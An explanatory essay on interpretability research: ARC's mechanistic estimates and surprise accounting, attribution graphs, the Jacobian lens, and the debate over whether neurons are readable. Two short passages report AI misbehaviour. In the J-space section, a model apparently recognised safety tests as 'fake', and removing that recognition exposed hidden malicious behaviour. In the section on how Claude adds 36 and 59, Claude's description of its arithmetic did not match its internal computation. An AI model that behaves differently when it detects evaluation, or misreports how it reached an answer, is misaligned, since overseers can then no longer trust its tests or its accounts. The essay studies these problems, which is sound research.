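The context prevents an explanation from just stating the answer. Without it, the explanation of the small network could be the number 0.564, which G would repeat. If b is the context, the task is to find the average output when b is fixed and only a is random. This average is about 0.399 if b is 0 and about 2.008 if b is 2. An explanation cannot list the averages for every b, but it can contain the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, from which G can calculate any of them.

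G only has to do well on average over random contexts. A context could be a complicated program, and ARC thinks it would be unreasonable to expect one fixed explanation to help with every possible program.

Even a perfect account of a network's structure may leave some computation to do. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect the output, which is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways of setting those ten bits. The 49% is an accident with no further explanation. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, G still has to check the 1,024 cases. If it has time to check only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. That is slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC conjectures only that G can match sampling in general. ARC expects G to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

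If the principle is true, a suitable explanation exists, but there may be no feasible way to find it. A second version therefore pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that takes a similar amount of time. The explaining algorithm would follow the training and build π as structure forms in the weights. An analysis that started from the finished weights might be hopeless in the worst case, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC hopes to get around this obstacle by watching the weights form.

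### Counting the surprises

ARC's second measure, *surprise accounting*, counts the bits of surprise that remain in a network's behaviour after someone has explained it. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing one fair coin toss carries one bit, and guessing ten in a row carries ten.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, each true or false, and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. The total surprise combines the coincidences that the explanation relies on with the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

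| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, how the AND and OR gates correspond | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so noticing that the last gate is an OR makes each TRUE less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total surprise by itself, but together with the pattern of the other gates, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half. One half must always be true, so the last OR gate always outputs TRUE.

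For ARC, whether 23 bits is good enough depends on how much optimisation produced the behaviour. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation. ARC says that we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected it. By this standard, a table of memorised facts can be a complete explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The standard therefore allows for the arbitrary facts about balloons and clowns that Lillicrap and Kording thought nobody could compress.

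Compact proofs similarly trade the length of a proof against the accuracy it guarantees, but surprise accounting measures both in the same unit. It also applies to explanations that are not proofs. ARC considers the worst-case assumptions in proofs too strict for large networks. A mechanistic estimate instead treats parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection, much as people expect, without proof, that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. When ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were. But a newly discovered connection can overturn such an estimate.

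Surprise accounting is also less objective than its arithmetic suggests. The OR gate adds one bit of surprise only because we assumed it was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the designer had chosen from sixteen equally likely types of gate, it would add four bits. For a trained network, there is no agreed list of alternatives, and the amount of optimisation is usually a rough guess.

### Networks of 10, 32 and 432 weights

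In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, partly to show how far researchers are from meeting either standard. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time, applying the same weights at every step.

The smallest of the three networks it describes has two neurons and 10 weights. It takes two numbers as input, so it only has to pick the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. If the inputs are p and q, the neurons in this version compute ReLU(q − p) and ReLU(p − q). For (3, 5) these are 2 and 0, which means the first number is smaller, and for (7, 2) they are 0 and 5, which means the second is smaller.

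The trained network does this less cleanly. It compares a multiple of p with a multiple of q, and the two multipliers depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the point (p, q) is in. In four of the regions, the right answer depends only on which multiplier is larger. The other two contain the near-ties, and there the multipliers are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network makes mistakes only when p and q are almost equal. Geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

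The explanation relies on the following coincidences:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the 10 weights, and for whether each of four particular weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- **4 bits** for which multiplier is larger in each of the four simple regions.
- **22 bits** for the two close matches between multipliers, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC says that this "plausibly matches" the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal, but ARC did not measure that optimisation. The only firm upper limit on it is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight took 32 bits.

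Checking every region works here because there are only six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps or layers, and each region adds at least one check that could have come out differently. In a deep network, the surprise in such an explanation would far exceed the number of bits in the weights, and therefore any possible amount of optimisation. Checking every region would still give the right accuracy, but it would take much longer than sampling, and ARC would not call it understanding.

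The second network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between regions. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure than in the first case. It also built an improved version of the network that is 99.99% accurate.

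The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what several of its neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum, calculated using the same identity as in the three-neuron network. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more each hold the maximum with one particular earlier number left out, minus the latest number. These two are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

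ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network that calculates all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is 99% accurate. Many interpretability researchers would present such findings as an explanation of the trained network. ARC does not, because it couldn't use them to estimate the 95.3% well. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that it could not interpret, and its descriptions of the five are approximations whose errors it did not track.

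ARC challenged others to find an estimate for this network that matches sampling, and some readers made progress in explaining how the network works. One reader found that four neurons closely follow a simple combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the activations move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The network was right every time when all numbers except the two largest were set to zero.

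The second reader's account came close to what ARC wanted, but it relied on correlations observed in the activations, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. The reader then began to work out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, the calculation is just multiplication and addition. None of this produced an estimate of the accuracy. As of mid-November 2026, ARC's blog had not announced a solution.

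### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for networks with n inputs and several hidden layers of n neurons each. The algorithm takes one particular set of random weights and estimates the network's average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input.

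The method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks the whole distribution of activations through the network, describing it with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

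The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs. When the network multiplies activations by weights, a simple rule gives the new cumulants. When the network applies ReLU, the algorithm approximates ReLU with polynomials and uses those to update the cumulants. The algorithm repeats this for each layer, keeping only cumulants up to some order K, and reads off the average at the end. The calculation that gave 0.564 for the small network was a simple version of this.

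In a wide random network, different neurons are only weakly related, so the cumulants that the algorithm drops tend to be small. But a neuron's relationship with itself doesn't weaken as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues had to treat those terms separately. Widening the network helped only with this correction, and the squared error then fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs takes about n² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². It saves time by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compact form. The proof covers networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². It also ignores constant factors that may be large.

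The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K was 4 or more. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

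The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, their estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

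Depth remains a serious weakness of cumulant methods. In June 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve on its algorithms and predicted that the best possible methods would avoid sampling. The first prize round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that its best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second round, which closed in October, to give cumulant methods a better chance. The contestant jamesrahenry compared the two approaches at various network sizes and found that formulas stopped beating sampling at about 24 layers for a width of 64, but only beyond 48 layers for a width of 1,024.

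Training creates a different problem, because it can build patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so their averages and covariances match those of three unrelated neurons. The pattern appears only in the third-order cumulant. In a trained network, such a pattern might involve many neurons, and there are far too many combinations to track.

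ARC hopes that an explanation could determine which combinations the algorithm tracks, with an update after each step of training. ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out with random weights. The update would be the inductive step. The ARC researcher who gave the working rule for "mechanistic" says that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

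The result still matters for the question of shortcuts, because it shows that finding a random network's average output over all inputs can take much less computation than running the network many times. This can be true even if the only way to find its output on a single input is to run it. But a random network doesn't follow any algorithm that a researcher would want to discover, so the method's success on random networks is weak evidence about whether it can explain what training adds.

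### From an average to a single case

A good estimate of an average does not explain why a network gave one result rather than another. The average of 0.564 is exactly right for the three-neuron network, but it does not explain why the output was 5 on (3, 5). The deduction behind the average does not explain it either, because it treats h2 and h3 separately and uses neither the fact that together they carry b nor the fact that the network returns the larger number.

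Estimating the network's loss takes more understanding. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the output and the larger input. To deduce that it is zero, we have to use the identity to show that the output equals max(a, b) for every pair. So ARC's proposal is more plausible for loss than for average output, the quantity Wu and colleagues mainly estimated.

When a person can follow the deduction, it may explain individual cases as well. The analysis of the 10-weight network gives an error rate of 1 in 13,000 and also shows where the errors are. If that network picked the wrong number from a near-tie, we could explain the mistake by the slight difference between its two multipliers, which we could not do from the error rate alone.

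An accurate estimate is also not enough to show that anyone understands the network. According to jamesrahenry, two teams in the contest found by trial and error that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 improved their results threefold, and nobody could say why. The adjusted formula has a lower squared error, but it is not fully mechanistic by ARC's own rule because the teams fitted the constant to examples. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not yet defined.

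If the explanation is a huge formal object, people can learn about a particular case only by asking the estimator further questions. The matching sampling principle allows for many questions, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over random ones. An estimator could meet that guarantee and still be badly wrong about the one situation that worries a safety researcher.

Questions about causes are harder still. For the image classifier that took snow as a sign of wolves, an estimator might correctly deduce the accuracy from a structure that includes both snow and muzzles. Explaining the classifier's answer for one photograph would also require determining which of the two was responsible. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists this as a separate challenge, that of checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation. ARC hoped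 to use such a check to detect when a network gets a good result for an unusual reason. According to the ARC researcher's 2026 account, nobody has managed to state that hope as a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why networks achieve a low average loss.

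## How much of a large language model's behaviour has been explained from its internals?

ARC works on averages, but most researchers who look inside language models have tried to explain particular outputs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, usually continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In an early success, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, the units that move information from one token to another (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

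Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences. The model kept 87% of its preference for "Mary" over "John". Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that scores like this vary a lot with the details of the ablation, such as whether researchers substitute an average or a value from another sentence, and whether they ablate whole parts or only the connections between them.

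The choice of test also changes the result in the three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers. On the input (3, 5), the neuron h2 alone gives exactly 5 if the other two neurons are set to zero. If they are set to their averages for bell-curve inputs, 0.564 and 0.399, the output is 5.165. The figure of 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, and it covers only one type of sentence.

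### Drawing a graph of one output

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. In March 2025, Anthropic published a more general method in *Circuit Tracing*. The method produces a diagram, called an *attribution graph*, for one output of a model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

The researchers first train a second network, made up of features, to imitate the model's neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. The training favours using few features at a time. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The *replacement model* is the original model with the second network in place of its neurons.

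The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between the original and the imitation at every layer and token, and add those differences to the imitation as fixed numbers called *error terms*. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. With these corrections, the imitation gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

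With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant, so a program can calculate every such effect and draw it as an arrow. The resulting graph runs from the tokens of the prompt, through features and error terms, to the possible next tokens. It is far too large to read, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar labels.

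The graph describes the replacement model, so it is still a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by intervening on the original. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

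### How Claude added 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, and a graph of its computation shows two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other set deals only with last digits, and includes a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 together and favours answers ending in 5. Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

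The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no written sum. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. An analyst who had seen the feature respond only to a journal citation would have had trouble guessing why.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph contained nothing like that. A complete trace of the same run would have included both sets of activations, but someone would still have had to discover that one stood for "about 92" and the other for "ends in 5".

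### What the error terms hide

The replacement model does much worse without its corrections. *Circuit Tracing* reports that, without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

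The replacement always reproduces the original's output when the error terms are included, so this agreement is no evidence that the graph explains anything. Suppose a researcher believes that the neuron h1 in the small network computes a − b, when it actually computes ReLU(a − b). On the input (7, 2), the two are equal and the error is zero. On (3, 5), the researcher's version gives −2 instead of 0, so the method adds an error term of 2, and the output is 5. The corrected output is right on both inputs even though the researcher is wrong about h1.

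An error term has arrows leading out but none leading in, so the graph can show that the unexplained part of a layer pushed the output towards "95", but not what in the prompt caused it to. *Circuit Tracing* therefore scores each graph by how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than errors. Any claim to have explained an output should include that score, because an output that depends mostly on error terms has been copied from the trace rather than explained.

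Attribution graphs also don't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another, because they take the original model's attention patterns as given. Wang and colleagues did explain this in one case, where GPT-2 small attends to "Mary" and not to "John". If the interesting part of a computation is how the model's attention is determined, an attribution graph may show very little of it.

### Training a model that is easier to read

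In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to be easier to analyse from the start, instead of imitating a finished model. In the sparsest models, training forced all but about one in a thousand weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

The models learned to continue Python programs, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations.

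The circuit for quotation marks consists of two neurons and a small part of one attention head. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and the other responds differently to single and double ones. Several layers later, the attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. These parts were sufficient for the task, since they still did it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. They were also necessary, since deleting them from the otherwise intact model ruined its performance.

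Sufficiency measured this way depends on the choice of ablation, as it did for GPT-2 small. The evidence is better here because the circuit is small enough for a person to follow each connection and see why it works, much as researchers could with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

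Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability. They also hadn't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their result shows that a language model can have small, complete circuits for simple tasks, but it doesn't explain any model that people use. They tried to link the parts of a sparse model to those of an existing ordinary one, but described this attempt as preliminary.

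### Words a model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took on a narrower task in an ordinary commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for activations that the model could readily put into words, whether or not it does. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small part of it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

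Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For a layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The symbol E stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a list of activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the lens's reading of the activations.

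In the small network, a small increase in b raises the output by the same amount on (3, 5) but has no effect on (7, 2), where a is larger. Averaged over random inputs, the output rises by half the increase in b. The lens also averages, so it picks up a general tendency that may not match what an activation does in a particular run. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, because they want to know what the model is disposed to say and not only what it does with a concept in a single context.

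In one experiment, researchers told the model to copy an unrelated sentence while computing 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the text the model was writing. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. They then replaced the activation pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model's answer changed to rugby.

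The patterns for all the words, combined a few at a time, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To test whether it has a special role, they split the model's full representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the J-space later in the computation, its success rate fell from 5% to zero.

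This result shows why a share of variation shouldn't be read as a share of an explanation, since 6–7% of the variation was responsible for nearly all of the model's reporting. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still speak fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's output. It appeared only when they asked for the next word's part of speech. The model used the grammatical rule in both cases, but a label for the rule entered the J-space only in the second. A lens that reads labels would therefore miss much of what the model can do.

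During safety tests, the lens gave words such as "fake" and "fictional", and deleting those representations sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account by using it to design a new kind of training. If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations. Deleting the new representations from the J-space removed most of the improvement. This result is stronger evidence for their account than a list of plausible words, because the prediction was surprising and could easily have failed.

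In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed much of workspace theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. However, the lens does not fully explain the model's computation. It showed "nine" and then "seven", but not how the model squared the 3 or subtracted the 2. It also works only for single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

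### Were the neurons readable all along?

Attribution graphs rely on an imitation of the model because researchers had come to believe that the model's own neurons were unreadable. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts over the same neurons. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, whose work on InceptionV1 had helped build that case, argued that it was wrong.

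In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says he and his colleagues found similar results to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of weights.

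Cammarata also re-examines the examples that had persuaded the field. In InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons in a form that later neurons could recover, but he reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

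Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This doesn't fit the hypothesis that networks mix unrelated concepts because they lack room, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest versions.

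He thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic do so because their function broadened during training. One neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy". It later came to respond to the abbreviation "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron would think it had two unrelated functions.

The retraining experiments are good evidence that tangled neurons are not inevitable, at least in image networks. The 90% figure is less certain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one thing or several is partly a matter of definition.

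### Tests of the neuron claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on 10 November, gave firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers deleted the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

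They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Denver. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the predictions in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron that such a method could repair.

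Shone and Dunlap (2026) found similar evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, which seem unrelated, but it adds "John" each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

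*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs for the same model both from learned features like Anthropic's and from the strongest neurons. Many of the learned features corresponded to single neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when the comparison used only their strongest activations, but clearly harder when it included weaker ones. So part of the disagreement about neurons is about whether their weak activations matter.

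In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
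|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It had not yet checked this for Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is. These results leave the claim about one main job untouched, and the group says that it will test that claim separately.

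### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a very different estimate from Cammarata's, replying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, which is also the source for his estimate. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind causal abstraction, considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thought the claim used the word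 "readable" too loosely.

Potts was speaking before Goodfire published its measurements in November. Those measurements at least partly refute the claim that the essay was a hunch, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the hard problems are as hard as before.

The two percentages can both be defensible because they are shares of different things. Cammarata's is the fraction of neurons whose function someone can name. Hilton's 0.01% concerns how the whole model works. There is no agreed unit for measuring that, so the figure is better read as a judgement than a measurement.

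The three-neuron network would get a perfect score on the first count, because each neuron responds to a single condition that a label can state in a few words. The neuron h1 fires when a is larger than b, h2 fires when b is positive, and h3 fires when b is negative. But someone who had only these labels would not know that the network returns the larger number. If an engineer changed the weight leading out of h3 from −1 to 1, every neuron would still fire on the same inputs and all three labels would still be correct, but the output on (−1, −4) would change from −1 to 7.

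Goodfire's researchers do better than this, because they also study what later neurons do with a neuron's output. With that information, the change to h3 would be obvious. Getting from three correct descriptions to the identity for the maximum would still take algebra, and a large model involves far more descriptions. At one per second, a person would need more than three days and nights to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, and would then have to work out how they combine. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question and thinks some readers have taken his claims too far.

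The two men may be thinking of different models. Goodfire studied models whose weights anyone can download, whereas the strongest models belong to companies that keep their designs secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to carry over to these models, but notes that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they do.

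Hilton's standard also reflects ARC's experience with much smaller networks. ARC could describe five neurons in its 432-weight network. Those five would be nearly a third of the total by Cammarata's way of counting, but they were not enough for ARC to deduce the network's accuracy.

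## Do explanations from the inside predict behaviour on new inputs?

Researchers can test whether they can predict a network's behaviour by writing down what they expect it to do on inputs nobody has tried, and then running the network on them. A label for every neuron would not show whether they can do this.

Rerunning the network always reveals its behaviour accurately, but only after the network has produced it. An attribution graph likewise describes a prompt that the model has already processed, and a mechanistic estimate gives an average over many inputs. An explanation adds something useful to the trace if it predicts behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

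New inputs can also distinguish between explanations that look equally good. In the three-neuron network, for instance, only a negative b shows that h3 does anything. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example from machine translation. A system might use gender directly or use profession as a stand-in, and we can tell which only by testing each explanation's predictions on unfamiliar data.

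### Predicting which rule a network learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could learn either one and be right at least 99% of the time. A new string such as )( satisfies only the counting rule, so a network's answer to it shows which rule the network follows.

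The researchers tried to predict this from attention patterns on the familiar strings alone. In some networks, an attention head distinguishes positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions, a distinction needed to apply the nesting rule. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

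Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows the grammatical rule begins its question with "Does", while a model that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. Of the models with a head that picks out the main auxiliary, 76% used the grammatical rule on new sentences, a modest gain over the rate for all 79 models, which was about 67% judging by the published figures.

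For the bracket networks, training settings were a better predictor than attention heads, except for combinations of settings that the predictor had never seen. Li and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen one of another kind. The attention heads scored 85%, while depth, width and one other training setting scored 95%. For unseen combinations, the settings scored 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the heads scored 73%.

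The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, the networks should have followed it less. Networks with one type of head did, but networks with another type followed it more, even though having that type of head predicted just as well that a network would follow the rule. In the question models, the ablation made almost no difference.

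So a head can reliably indicate which rule a network follows while working against that rule. Prediction does not require the right mechanism, as Ptolemy's model of planetary motion showed. Li and colleagues accept this and compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance without tracing the cause. The method also relies on comparing many similar networks, which someone with a single new model usually cannot do.

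But running the ablations only on familiar strings would have been misleading. They lowered accuracy on those strings by just 0.6% on average, and the size of the effect was a poor guide to what the same ablation would do on new strings. Tests on familiar strings also would not have shown that eighteen of the one-layer networks judged new strings almost entirely by whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule would have failed on many of the strings the networks had learned to classify correctly.

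### Simplified copies

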